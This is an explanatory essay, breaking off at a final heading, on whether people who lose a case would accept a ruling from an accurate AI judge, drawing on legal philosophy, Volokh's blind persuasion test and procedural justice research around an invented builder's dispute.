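# Would people accept losing a case to an accurate AI judge?

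## What an accurate AI judge is, and what it means to accept a loss

An AI judge is an AI system that decides a legal dispute itself rather than advising a human who decides. Judges, lawyers and social scientists disagree about whether people would put up with one. The question matters most for people who lose, because courts depend on losing parties living with rulings they dislike. A ruling from a machine may be harder to live with, even when the machine is usually right. Whether it is harder and whether it should be are separate questions, but both depend on what makes any ruling acceptable.

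In an invented case, a woman who runs a small building firm has refitted a café. The contract required the café's owner to sign for any extra work. Halfway through the job, the builder moved a wall and rewired the kitchen, neither of which was in the plans, and she now claims $40,000 for it. She says the owner stood in the kitchen, told her to go ahead, and promised to do the paperwork later. The owner denies it, and nobody else was there. Both sides send their statements and documents to an AI judge. It finds that she has not proved that the conversation took place, and that spoken approval would not have replaced the signature anyway, so it dismisses the claim. The builder remembers the conversation and is still sure she is right.

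### What a judge does

Oldfather's *The Standard Model of Judging* starts from a prototype that the scholar Martin Shapiro drew from the literature on courts. In this prototype, an independent judge applies existing legal rules after the two sides have argued against each other, and declares one right and the other wrong. Shapiro thought that almost no real court fits this description, and Oldfather agrees that judges do much else, such as running bankruptcies and overseeing school systems. The builder's case, however, fits the prototype closely.

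Even here the judge's work has several parts. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) divide it into the steps law students learn: identify the issue, find the rule, apply it and conclude. They point out that these steps leave out finding the facts, which takes up much of any trial. The judge in the builder's case must therefore first work out what happened in the kitchen, then choose the right rule, in the version in force at the time, and apply it to those facts. If the evidence doesn't establish what happened, rules on the burden of proof determine who loses. Some rules also leave room for discretion because they use words like "reasonable". For example, if the builder had won without an agreed price, the judge would have had to set a reasonable one. A judge cannot refuse to decide because the law is unclear, and must give reasons that the parties,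 an appeal court and the public can check.

Oldfather distinguishes between resolving a past dispute and setting a rule for future ones. A trial judge in a rural Minnesota county mostly does the first, ruling on one search or one contract. The US Supreme Court and other high courts, those at or near the top of a legal system, use a single dispute to settle a rule for everyone who comes after. Courts do both jobs, and the best result for one builder might make a bad rule for builders in general.

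### Three things "accurate" could mean

In the plainest sense, an accurate judge gets the facts right, such as whether the owner spoke those words. Oldfather describes a group of early twentieth-century American lawyers, the "fact skeptics", who held that verdicts would be unpredictable even if the rules were perfectly clear, because somebody still has to decide which witness to believe, and a key witness may have a bad day. AI does not obviously solve this problem because, as Linna and Linna observe, further training on legal texts does not help a model work out whether a person was in a particular place at a particular time.

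Because of the burden of proof, a judge can apply the law correctly and still be wrong about what happened. Suppose the owner did say it, but the only evidence is the builder's word against the owner's, and neither is more convincing. A judge who follows the rules must reject the claim, because the builder had to prove it. An AI judge that never misapplied a rule of evidence would still rule against some people who were telling the truth, and those people have the best grounds for refusing to accept the result.

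An accurate judge must also get the law right. Many legal questions have one answer, but others have several that a good lawyer could defend. Oldfather teaches first-year students an example from Wisconsin, which punishes theft more severely when the thief takes property "from the person of another". The defendant had taken a purse that hung from the handle of a wheelchair. If the property must be touching the victim's skin, then picking a pocket does not count, which is absurd. If her clothes count as part of her, perhaps the wheelchair does too, but then it is hard to say why a bicycle or a car would not. Respectable legal reasoning supports either result, so an "accurate" judge can at most give one of the defensible answers. Similarly, if earlier decisions on spoken go-aheads conflict, the builder can fairly complain that the judge chose which answer to give. Oldfather notes that where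 the law is uncertain, the rule will not seem to the losing side to have existed before the ruling.

The remaining sense of "accurate" is agreement with good human judges. Sir Geoffrey Vos, until recently Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, seems to have had something like this in mind. In a lecture to Scottish judges, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicted programs able to decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges". Agreement can be counted, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion is "intrinsically difficult to measure", as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write in *Man and Machine*. They reviewed research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, partly because that field offers clear benchmarks, such as whether police rearrest a person. But a machine scored on its agreement with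 human judges would do well by copying their mistakes and would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also explain why a high accuracy percentage can mislead. If fewer than 5 percent of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time. The same problem could arise in court. If 95 of every 100 claimants suing over unpaid bills deserved to win, an AI judge that always found for the claimant would be right 95 percent of the time, but it would wrong every defendant who had a good defence.

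Accuracy is therefore best defined by the first two senses together, as how often a judge reaches the result that the facts and the law require. Agreement with good human judges is only evidence of accuracy, though researchers who test AI judges may have little else to go on. The record of AI as an adviser doesn't settle much either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and they stress that a tool could predict better than judges on its own and still fail to improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

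### Having the right to rule, and seeming to have it

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to rule and ought to be obeyed. Justified legitimacy is actually having that right, whatever people believe. A decision-maker can have either one without the other. The builder might wrongly think that a machine had no right to decide her case, or wrongly accept its authority because its ruling sounded learned. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy, but it takes an argument to show that legitimacy is justified.

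A South African case from July 2026 shows why accuracy may not supply that argument. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes *FJL v TGO*, in which two parents disagreed over whether their children should leave a private school. An acting judge ruled that the children should stay for the time being, and three appeal judges reached the same result. But the acting judge's judgment contained 11 discrepancies, including a reference to a case that does not exist. One of the appeal judges, Justice Ingrid Opperman, thought an AI "hallucination" was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, though she made no finding that anyone had used AI. She wrote that if a machine had been the true decision-maker, that would have breached the constitutional right to a fair public hearing. Her reasoning implies that a correct result would not have excused the breach.

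Vos expects AI decisions to be reliable, but he doubts that an AI could be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. He raised this doubt in *AI in Arbitration* (2026), a speech on arbitration, in which the parties choose a decision-maker to settle their dispute privately. He acknowledged that others disagree.

These points concern what the law now permits, and legislatures can change the law. Even if they did, whether a machine *should* have the last word on someone's rights would remain an open question. In the Scottish lecture, Vos answers that people should give up a human decision only with informed consent, and only after careful public debate and new legislation. This is a claim about justified legitimacy, so an opinion poll could not refute it.

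### Five ways to ask how she took it

Suppose the AI judge also orders the builder to pay $2,000 towards the owner's costs. Researchers could ask her several questions about how she took the loss, and her answers might not match.

They could ask whether she is satisfied. She is not, because she is $42,000 worse off than she expected to be. Satisfaction tends to follow outcome favourability, meaning whether, and by how much, a decision went a person's way, so a study that asks losers only about satisfaction may reveal little beyond the fact that they lost. They could instead ask whether the procedure was fair, and she might well say yes, because she got to make her case, the ruling dealt with each of her points, and the owner got no special treatment. Researchers use the term procedural justice for how fair people think the way a decision was made is, apart from its result.

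Acceptance is a losing party's willingness to treat the ruling as settling the matter. It differs from both agreement and compliance. The builder accepts the ruling if she writes off the money and stops arguing with the owner, even if she still fully believes her own account. Compliance is only doing what the ruling orders. She could comply without accepting the ruling if she paid the $2,000 the day before the bailiffs were due, then spent the next year telling other tradesmen that a machine robbed her. She could also accept the ruling but fail to comply because she doesn't have $2,000.

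Some of these are hard for an observer to tell apart. A builder who does not appeal may have accepted her loss, or she may have decided that an appeal costs too much. Vos also told the arbitration lawyers that people need days or months to come to terms with an unwelcome outcome, however fast the machine produced it. If so, a questionnaire given to the builder an hour after the ruling may record her anger but miss acceptance that comes months later.

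Last, there is support for the court itself, meaning whether she would bring her next dispute to it or want it to keep its powers. She could hate this ruling and still want the court to exist, or decide not to contest it and still vote for a politician who promised to abolish AI judges. Political scientists are especially interested in diffuse support, which is loyalty to an institution that does not depend on liking its latest decision.

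### Why losers are the test

Winners seldom complain about a court, and the café owner has every reason to think the AI judge wise. Even a court that decided cases by tossing a coin would satisfy half its users. Sir Robert Megarry, a 20th-century English judge, often said that the most important person in the courtroom is the one who is about to lose. Cretney (2008), in *Robert Edgar Megarry*, suggests that this belief may have shaped his patience in a claim by the people of Ocean Island over damage from phosphate mining. The court spent three weeks visiting the area and sat for 206 days, and Megarry let the islanders amend their case very late. He then wrote a judgment of more than 100,000 words, telling them that the law entitled them to nothing but that a responsible government would provide for them anyway.

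Courts also need losers to cooperate, because no state could force all of them to comply. Oldfather traces courts to the need for something better than feuds and duels between strangers, and every court is backed by the community's power to make the loser pay. British judges met the limits of that power in 1972, when a union ignored an order from the National Industrial Relations Court, a new body that parts of the labour movement hated. Cretney says the employers then asked the High Court for an order instead, apparently because they believed the union would respect it. Megarry refused, because Parliament had given such disputes to the industrial court alone. The industrial court later jailed five dockers for disobedience, and the House of Lords had to provide a way to release them. Nobody found out whether the union would have obeyed the High Court, but the employers expected obedience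 to depend on who gave the order, which is also the worry about an AI judge.

People who lose a case pay close attention to who decided it. Milo was once an arbitrator's assistant and wrote the first draft of an award, following the arbitrator's views. The losing company was furious, and became angrier when it learned from the fee notes that Milo had written the draft. It challenged the award all the way to South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal and lost there too, because the parties had agreed to the assistant's help. One case proves little, but in this one the loser objected to who drafted the decision even though the drafter was human.

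### Where AI stands, and three views of the builder's loss

At the end of 2026, AI mostly assists judges. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the 112 US federal judges who answered a December 2025 survey had used an AI tool in their judicial work, mainly for legal research. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* commits judges in England and Wales to AI that will "support but not replace" their decisions. Arbitration has gone a step further, as the American Arbitration Association has opened an AI arbitrator to parties in some construction disputes who opt in, though a human arbitrator must still approve each award (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

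There are three views about what would make the builder's loss acceptable. Each can be a prediction about what she would do or a claim about what she would have good reason to do. The first is that a ruling is acceptable if it is correct and its reasons stand up to checking, so an accurate AI judge would be enough. The second is that fair treatment matters most, especially voice, the chance to put one's side to the decision-maker before the decision. If the builder had that, it should matter little whether a person or a machine ruled against her. The third is that judging is something humans must do for one another, so a machine's ruling would lack authority over her even if it were polite and right about both the kitchen and the contract.

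## The view that correct and well-reasoned rulings are enough

The builder went to court to find out what her contract entitled her to. If the AI judge told her correctly and gave good reasons, it is hard to say what else the court owed her. D'Amato made a version of this argument in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977).

D'Amato, an American law professor, assumed for the sake of argument that legal theorists had made the law fully determinate, so that existing law gave an answer even in the hardest case. A lawyer would type in the facts, and the computer would compare them with earlier cases and return a number. The claimant would win if the number was positive, and the defendant would win if it was negative. A number near zero meant a close case. The same facts would always produce the same number.

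D'Amato then asked what people would lose along with the human judge, and whether "judgment" was a polite word for arbitrariness or bias. He gave the example of a judge who favours deferential litigants without realising it. Nobody would want to keep that trait, and D'Amato thought a computer would lack it unless someone programmed it in. He added that many people believe judges cannot escape their prejudices or their privileged place in society, so computers might make the law seem more impartial to them. He offered no evidence for this prediction about perceived legitimacy.

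D'Amato was more cautious than his title suggests. He wanted to start with procedural questions, such as which state's law applies, because parties spend heavily on arguing about them and a mistake does little harm. He thought criminal cases would be the worst place to begin. He also worried that computers would stop the law from developing, and that people might find justice dehumanised if computers went on to decide the substance of their disputes. His computer did not find facts. It could have ruled that the builder needed a signature and not just spoken approval, but a jury or other fact-finder would have had to decide what the owner said in the kitchen, the part of the ruling she most resents.

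Two years later, Moor (1979) argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* that evidence should play a significant part in assessing computers as decision-makers. Applying this to judges requires a way to measure how good a ruling is.

### A contest between judges and a machine

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Volokh, also a law professor, proposed a test named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. Suppose ten human judges and an AI each write opinions in the same ten cases, including the builder's. A panel of experts, perhaps ten retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The AI passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human contestant's.

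On Volokh's approach, an AI judge has to match only the average human judge, because that is who it would replace. He compares this to self-driving cars, which need only drive as well as ordinary drivers, and that is not a very high standard. The relevant average depends on the job, so an AI candidate for the US Supreme Court would have to match experienced appeal judges. Showing that an AI judge makes mistakes is therefore an objection only if human judges make fewer or less serious ones.

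Volokh first imagines a program that writes legal arguments for clients and regularly beats human lawyers at it. Such a program could write the best possible opinion for each side of the builder's case, compare the two, and choose the one more likely to persuade. A court could start by using it to draft opinions for a human judge. If judges hardly ever needed to change the drafts, and the program also passed the blind test, the court could let it decide cases itself, much as a law firm makes a trusted associate a partner. Volokh thinks that keeping a human in charge after that point would let the human's prejudices back in.

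He accepts that an AI can absorb prejudices from past cases. But testers can give it the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race and erasing its memory of the first hearing before the second, a test nobody can reliably run on a human judge.

Questions of fact need a different test, because a persuasive account of what happened may still be false. Volokh would show the contestants recordings of witnesses in cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps from conclusive evidence they have withheld. The builder's case contains no such evidence, and neither do many real disputes. Volokh replies that if an AI finds the truth as often as human judges do in cases the organisers can check, there is no reason to trust it less than human judges in cases that can't be checked.

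In a lecture that Axios reported in *Can judging be automated?* (2018), Volokh argued that once a test has shown that human judges do worse work than an AI, it is hard to explain why anyone should prefer them.

### What a persuaded panel proves

Volokh would evaluate an AI judge by whether its opinions persuade, because people disagree about which rulings are correct, and one reader may find several answers defensible. Every reader can still say whether an opinion convinced them. By "persuade" he means bringing the reader to agree, not just impressing them with clever lawyering. An evaluator whom the AI keeps persuading believes that its rulings are correct, and so can hardly call it a bad judge.

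That is partly fair, but the evaluators could be wrong. In the South African dispute over school places, a judgment cited a case that does not exist, and a panel that did not look up the citations might have found it convincing. Volokh relies on retired judges' long experience of resisting manipulation, but they gained that experience against human advocates. A program that compares possible opinions and keeps the most convincing one will also tend to find whatever wrongly convinces the panel. Volokh concedes that when a ruling depends on how a new rule will work in practice, success in the contest may only reflect the evaluators' poor foresight.

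The test therefore provides evidence of accuracy but does not guarantee it. People usually have less evidence than this about the accuracy of human judges, whom governments choose largely on credentials, reputation and politics. The panel would also need to check citations and include cases whose answers are beyond serious dispute.

Volokh's view that it doesn't matter how the machine works is more contentious. He imagines a Judge Hal, which applies programmed legal rules, and a Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. He would give Robby the job if the panel found its opinions more persuasive. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even an AI that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

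Someone who cares only about results still has reason to worry about a judge that relies on correlations, since a correlation that held in every test case might fail in an unusual one. More varied testing could reduce that worry. Testing can't answer the objection that a correct ruling reached this way is defective in itself, but that objection is not about accuracy.

On this view, the AI's written reasons also don't have to describe how it actually reached its decision. Volokh points out that human judges often cannot say why they believed one witness over another, and that they too offer explanations they hope will persuade. He expects that an AI judge would have to explain its decisions more fully, because it has no character or oath of office for people to trust. The builder could check whether the AI's reasons support the result, even if she could never learn how it reached that result.

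### Why the builder should do as it says

A government could use the contest to decide which judge to appoint, but that does not explain why the builder should follow a ruling she believes is wrong. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes the underlying puzzle as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His general answer, which he called the service conception of authority, is roughly that an authority earns its position by helping people do what they already have reason to do.

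The central condition is the normal justification thesis. As *The Service Conception* states it, a person must conform better to the reasons that apply to her apart from the authority's commands if she intends to be guided by those commands than if she does not. The builder had reason to collect what the owner owed her and no more, whether or not a court heard the case.

Suppose she has ten disputes with customers over her working life. On her own, she would judge six correctly, because she knows more about walls than about contracts and tends to favor her own side. An accurate AI judge would get nine right. If she always follows its rulings, she treats herself and her customers correctly in nine disputes, rather than the six she would get right by following it only when she agrees.

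This is why Raz thinks a ruling does more than add another reason to weigh. In a passage that Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Raz writes that an authority's decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". The builder may still believe that the owner owes her $40,000, but she should stop acting on that belief. That is very close to accepting the ruling without agreeing with it. The thesis also doesn't require the authority to be human.

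But she was in the kitchen and the AI judge was not, so if she is honest and remembers correctly, she knows better than any judge whether the conversation took place. The thesis gives her little reason to defer on that point. One reply is that people who misremember can feel just as certain, and she may not be able to tell whether she is one of them. Another is that she would have lost over the signature anyway, and the AI judge is better placed than she is to decide that issue.

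Raz also limits authority to matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Even if a program could pick better husbands than most women do, it would have no authority over whom the builder marries. Her claim for $40,000 is different, because the money belongs either to her or to the owner, and neither of them can fairly settle the question alone.

The limit matters more when a ruling decides how a whole country will live, because a people may have reason to settle some questions for itself even if it settles them less well. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. Volokh allows for this concern by suggesting that an all-human council could review an AI supreme court's most controversial decisions. He also accepts that choosing an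 AI for such a court might remain political, since competing models would differ in their approach to the law.

### Knowing better and being in charge

If the café owner had run the dispute through an excellent AI at home instead of going to court, and sent the builder a flawless ruling with an order to pay $2,000, the builder could have ignored it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring from someone's greater knowledge that they have a right to rule. *The Role of Authority* similarly argues, against Raz, that being able to do an authority's job is not enough to give anyone authority.

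The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks accuracy alone is enough to make someone a judge. The best reply is to admit this and point out that human judges do not get their power from expertise alone either. A retired judge who overheard the argument in the café could not have ordered anyone to pay, however well she knew the law, because she no longer held the legal office that gives a judge that power. Volokh thinks AI judges would likewise generally need special constitutional authorisation, backed by more than a bare majority, probably after long experience of AI in lesser roles. An AI could then be appointed for its accuracy, but its right to rule would come from the appointment.

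This reply keeps most of the view, but correct and well-reasoned rulings are now enough only if a legitimate process appointed the AI. Even that may not satisfy Estlund, who thinks political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, not just to a large majority. The builder may have voted against AI judges, but her vote alone cannot settle the matter, because many people never agreed to human judges either. The answer depends on whether she has a reasonable objection to a machine that she would not have to a person, and that objection would have to concern something other than how often the machine is right.

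### The panel and the person who lost

Volokh concludes that whether to use AI judges depends chiefly on whether they persuade "the representatives that we have selected to evaluate those opinions". But an opinion could persuade all ten evaluators without persuading the builder, who is not one of them. The panel has nothing at stake and does not know which opinions came from a machine, and its retired judges have spent their careers reading legal arguments. The builder has lost money, knows that an AI judge decided her case, and may be unable to tell an accurate ruling from one that only sounds accurate. She also remembers the conversation that the AI judge found unproved.

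Volokh sees part of this difficulty. He writes that judicial opinions try to persuade the parties that the result is right, or at least that the judge has considered their arguments thoughtfully. The second aim is more realistic for someone who has just lost. He also notes that a few words of sympathy or respect can help a loser accept the result, but may not work coming from a machine that nobody thinks is sincere. He allows that if the public did not accept AI judges as legitimate, this might be reason enough to reject them, even if the public's views were irrational.

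His argument depends heavily on public acceptance, which he predicts will come. He argues that people need not fear that an AI judge is friends with the other side's lawyer or wants to be re-elected, and he suspects that cheaper and faster justice would overcome any remaining unease. He also points out that people get used to new inventions. In 1969, a Harris poll found that 26 percent of Americans approved of in vitro fertilisation and 62 percent disapproved. By 1978, a Gallup poll found 60 percent in favour and 28 percent against.

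Those polls show that public opinion about a technology can reverse within a decade, but most respondents would never need the treatment, and losing a case is more personal. A country could come to approve of AI judges by the same margin while people who lost before them still refused to treat their cases as settled. Raz's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns what the builder ought to do, and she may not do it. Whether she would accept the ruling is a question of fact. Studies of how accurate people believe AI judges to be are relevant, but the most direct evidence would come from people who have lost.

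## The view that fair treatment wins acceptance, whoever gives it

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people respond to decisions that go against them. Their main finding is that people care a great deal about how a decision was made, even when they lose. In a review of this research, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, MacCoun (2005) counted almost 700 articles with the phrase "procedural justice" in their abstracts. If the finding applies to the builder, she could accept losing her $40,000 claim as long as the court treated her fairly, perhaps even if the judge was a machine.

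### Control over the case and control over the result

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, began this research with their book *Procedural Justice* (1975). They compared ways of settling disputes by who held two kinds of control. Decision control is the power to dictate the result. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains process control as control over finding and choosing the information on which the decision will rest.

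If the builder and the café owner bargain with each other, they keep both kinds of control. If they go to a mediator, they give up some control over the process but can still refuse any deal. In an idealised adversary trial, associated with England and the United States, they hand over the decision but present their own evidence and arguments. In an idealised inquisitorial trial, associated with continental Europe, the judge also runs the investigation, so they control neither the process nor the decision. Like any judge, an AI judge would take away the builder's decision control, but it could leave her with process control.

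Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of the book describes an experiment in which students were accused of business espionage. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing either way. Each student then went through an adversary or an inquisitorial trial and was found guilty or not guilty. Both the accused students and the onlookers favoured the adversary trial. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred it when the researchers offered them a choice of four procedures, although French and German courts work differently.

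A later experiment is closer to the builder's situation because its participants knew they were in the right. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe they faced a charge they knew they were innocent of. The students saw the verdict as fairer, more satisfying, more accurate and less biased after an adversary trial. So even people who knew the truth judged a verdict's accuracy partly by the trial that led to it.

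Thibaut and Walker also tested which parts of the adversary trial people liked. They varied whether there were two lawyers or one, whether the lawyer was on the client's side, and whether the client chose the lawyer. Each feature raised participants' satisfaction by about the same amount, but onlookers cared only that there were two lawyers. Surveys about AI judges could therefore mislead, because people who read about somebody else's case may overlook things that matter to the person in it. In another experiment, a judge who intervened a lot seemed no less just than a passive one. If the same is true of machines, an AI judge could question the builder closely without seeming unfair.

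Diamond and Zeisel doubted that college students could represent the public. They also thought the experiments had made the two systems look more different than they are, since European lawyers also propose evidence and ask questions. The results are therefore a poor reason for a country to adopt American trials. Later research gives more support to the narrower idea that people want to present their own case. MacCoun reports that people rate inquisitorial procedures more favourably when they get a chance to speak.

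Process control may make a judge less accurate, however. In an experiment Sevier describes, students gathered facts for a court. Those working for a client passed on almost none of the facts that hurt the client, while neutral investigators passed on helpful and harmful facts at nearly the same rate. But Thibaut and Walker found that decision-makers were more biased by reading about similar cases of lawbreaking when one neutral presenter gave them all the evidence than when two opponents did. So it is unclear whether an AI judge would make fewer mistakes if it ran the investigation itself.

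The builder might not mind if it did. Thibaut and Walker treated every lawsuit as mainly a conflict over who gets what, which they thought called for an adversarial trial. But in Sevier's experiments, members of the public saw some legal disputes, such as "whodunit" murder cases, as mainly about finding the truth. They were more willing to accept a tribunal's authority and decision when its procedure suited the dispute. The builder's case depends partly on whether a conversation took place, so she might be content with a judge that was good at finding out whether it did.

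### Being heard too late

Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control because it improved their chances of a good result. One way to test this is to let people speak when what they say can no longer affect the result.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley describe an experiment in which an experimenter set students a goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was the fairest. But those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did.

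The students evidently cared about influence, since speaking early was better than speaking late. But speaking late was still better than staying silent, so they must have cared about something else too. Accuracy alone does not provide this other benefit. Even if the AI judge could work out the right answer from the contract alone, the builder might want to tell it about the conversation in the kitchen.

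Missing a work goal in a laboratory is much less serious than losing $40,000. A late chance to speak also does not always help. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) point out in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people must also feel heard and believe their participation is not a sham. They cite a study by Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones, who found that speaking up made a procedure seem less fair when people had little influence.

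MacCoun tells a story about a colleague who watched a judge and the lawyers in an injury case agree on a settlement without their clients. The claimant's lawyer warned that she might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. After she had told her story, she agreed to the settlement.

The judge may have been kind to the builder or may have manipulated her. MacCoun takes seriously the worry that officials can use politeness and a hearing as an easy way to distract people from unfair results. He cites the sociologist Erving Goffman's essay on how con artists "cool the mark out", calming victims so they accept their loss and go home quietly. An AI judge could give every losing party a patient hearing at very little cost, even when the hearing could not affect the result. If the builder accepted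 her loss after such a hearing, that would show that the AI judge had perceived legitimacy, but not that it had any right to rule.

### What people look for in a judge

In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, the psychologist Tom Tyler lists four elements that make a procedure seem fair. Voice and neutrality concern how the decision is made, while respect and trustworthy motives concern how the decision-maker treats people. Neutrality means deciding by consistent rules without favouring either side. A judge has trustworthy motives if they sincerely try to do right by the people in front of them. The American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness and Public Satisfaction* urges judges to pay close attention to all four elements.

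Thibaut and Walker argue that the value of a fair procedure is instrumental, in that people care about it because they expect it to bring a better result. The builder's account might persuade the judge, and a neutral judge is more likely to be persuaded. This explains why people value voice and neutrality, but it explains respect less well, because a judge can be polite while getting the law wrong.

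Lind and Tyler's explanation is that people depend on groups that could neglect them or throw them out, so they watch how those in charge treat them for signs of where they stand. If a judge interrupts the builder and gets her name wrong, she may conclude that people like her don't count, and that would hurt even if she won. This could also be why people value the chance to speak even after the decision, since it shows that somebody thinks their view deserves a hearing.

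MacCoun cites several findings that fit this explanation. Fair procedure has more effect on people who feel included in the group and on people who score high on a "need to belong" scale. It usually matters more when the authority is a member of the person's own group. It matters less to people who identify strongly with a minority and only weakly with the wider society. These patterns would be surprising if people cared only about results.

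People may also judge procedures differently before and after a decision. Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind found that before people knew the outcome, they preferred procedures that seemed likely to get them the best result. Once they knew it, they judged the procedure by how well it had treated them. So the builder might choose an AI judge because she thinks it gives her the best odds, and then resent it because of how it treated her, which she hadn't considered when she chose.

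Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos combined the two kinds of concern in fairness heuristic theory. It assumes that people who hand over control of their future want to know whether they can trust whoever now has it. When people can't tell whether the result is fair, they judge it by the fairness of the process. When they know the result but not the process, they can use the fairness of the result to judge the process.

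Experiments support this. Voice mattered less when people already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, and when they learned the result before the process. It also mattered less when they knew what other people had received (van den Bos, Lind and colleagues, 1997, *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know*). MacCoun cautions that most direct tests were done in laboratories and that voice rarely stopped mattering altogether.

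According to the theory, process should matter most in a situation like the builder's. She can't easily check the ruling on the signature, and she doesn't know how other builders have fared. If AI judges are new, she also has little idea whether to trust one, so a good hearing should matter more to her than it would with a judge she already trusted. The hearing might matter less as AI judges built up a public record of accuracy.

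### What an AI judge could offer the builder

Voice looks like the easiest element for an AI judge to provide. Chen and colleagues note that computers can transcribe speech, answer questions, summarise documents and spot contradictions. A busy judge might give the builder twenty minutes, but an AI judge could let her talk all afternoon and ask her exactly what the owner said, where each of them was standing and why she didn't insist on a signature. It should hear her before it decides, and its ruling should address what she said. Chen and colleagues report that the people who demand reasons are usually those who lost, and that people accept explanations more readily when they are specific and seem sincere.

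Neutrality is harder to establish, because the builder has to be able to see it. An AI judge has no friends to favor and doesn't get tired, but she may reasonably suspect that it learned from past cases to distrust small builders. She would learn little about her own ruling from a general description of how the system works. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, argue that litigants who don't know why a system produced an output can't tell whether it had good grounds. They also distinguish explanations of how a system actually reached its answer from explanations that are merely plausible. A merely plausible explanation could make a biased judge look neutral.

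Metikoš and van Domselaar describe a 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision was made, mainly so that they can contest it. They think this right would cover an AI judge that decided cases by itself.

People often fail to show the respect that an AI judge might seem unable to give. MacCoun mentions a Los Angeles strip club owner whose case came before the city council on Hawaiian Shirt Day. The council members, wearing Hawaiian shirts, visibly ignored his lawyer's presentation and then ruled against him. An appeal court held that citizens were entitled to courteous treatment. An AI judge would at least never look bored, and it could use the builder's name correctly and explain the ruling without talking down to her. She might discount all this because the machine gives up nothing to do it, whereas a human judge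 who listens closely gives her time that could have gone to someone else.

Trustworthy motives are the hardest element for an AI judge. It may have no motives, and even if it has some, its builder has no familiar way to tell what they are. In *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy*, Tyler and Sevier (2014) found that the public's view of courts' legitimacy depended most on whether people thought courts and judges were trustworthy and concerned about them. Whether courts allowed voice and decided neutrally mattered less. An AI judge that gives long hearings and has a clean record on bias might therefore still not win acceptance.

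The builder could instead trust the people responsible for the AI judge. If the judges and officials who chose it, tested it and corrected its mistakes seemed to care about getting cases like hers right, she might see it as their way of doing that. If they seemed to care mainly about saving money, its polite wording could make things worse.

### Talking to something that may not understand

Some research suggests that people would respond to an AI judge's behaviour much as they respond to a person's. In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people apply the rules of social life to computers, an idea known as "computers are social actors". In studies of this idea that Chen and colleagues summarise, people rated a computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a person asked. They also liked computers that flattered them, and took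 advice on "masculine" topics from computers presented as male. They did this even though they knew the rules didn't really apply to machines.

If people are polite to a computer they know has no feelings, they might also feel better after telling their story to an AI judge. Chen and colleagues make this prediction, and in their experiments people rated an AI judge's procedure as fairer when it included a hearing. But Nass's studies mostly concerned manners and first impressions. People lose nothing by being gentle with a computer that asks for feedback, whereas accepting an AI judge's ruling would mean giving up a $40,000 claim.

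A deeper objection is that voice requires a listener who understands. The legal scholar Lon Fuller thought court decisions differ from other decisions because the people affected can present evidence and reasoned arguments. On this view, the builder has not really taken part if the AI judge only processes her words. Chen and colleagues raise the same worry about machines that "hear without comprehending and utter without intention".

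They support it with a 2017 test in which ungrammatical distractions added to a passage cut some programs' reading accuracy from over 75 percent to 7 percent. That is weak evidence about today's far more capable systems. The philosophical version of the objection, which goes back to John Searle, does not depend on such failures. Searle argued that a machine could produce perfect Chinese sentences by following rules without understanding any of them, so higher accuracy would not prove that a machine understands what it reads.

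Chen and colleagues reply that people's reactions may not depend on whether machines truly understand. This prediction is plausible, because the builder can't see into a human judge's mind either. She infers that a judge has understood her from the judge's questions and responses to her points, and an AI judge could give her the same signs. But this supports only the claim that people would see an AI judge as legitimate, not that it would be legitimate. If signs of listening were all that mattered, the judge in the empty courtroom would have given the claimant everything she was owed.

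A better reply is that a hearing has a point if what people say in it can change the result. A court could check this by adapting Volokh's test for prejudice. It would change a relevant fact in the builder's statement, instead of a defendant's race, and see whether the ruling changed when it should. An AI judge that passed many such tests would be responding to what litigants say, whatever was going on inside it. That would make the hearing useful, but it might not satisfy someone who wanted to be understood.

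### Which explanation predicts trouble

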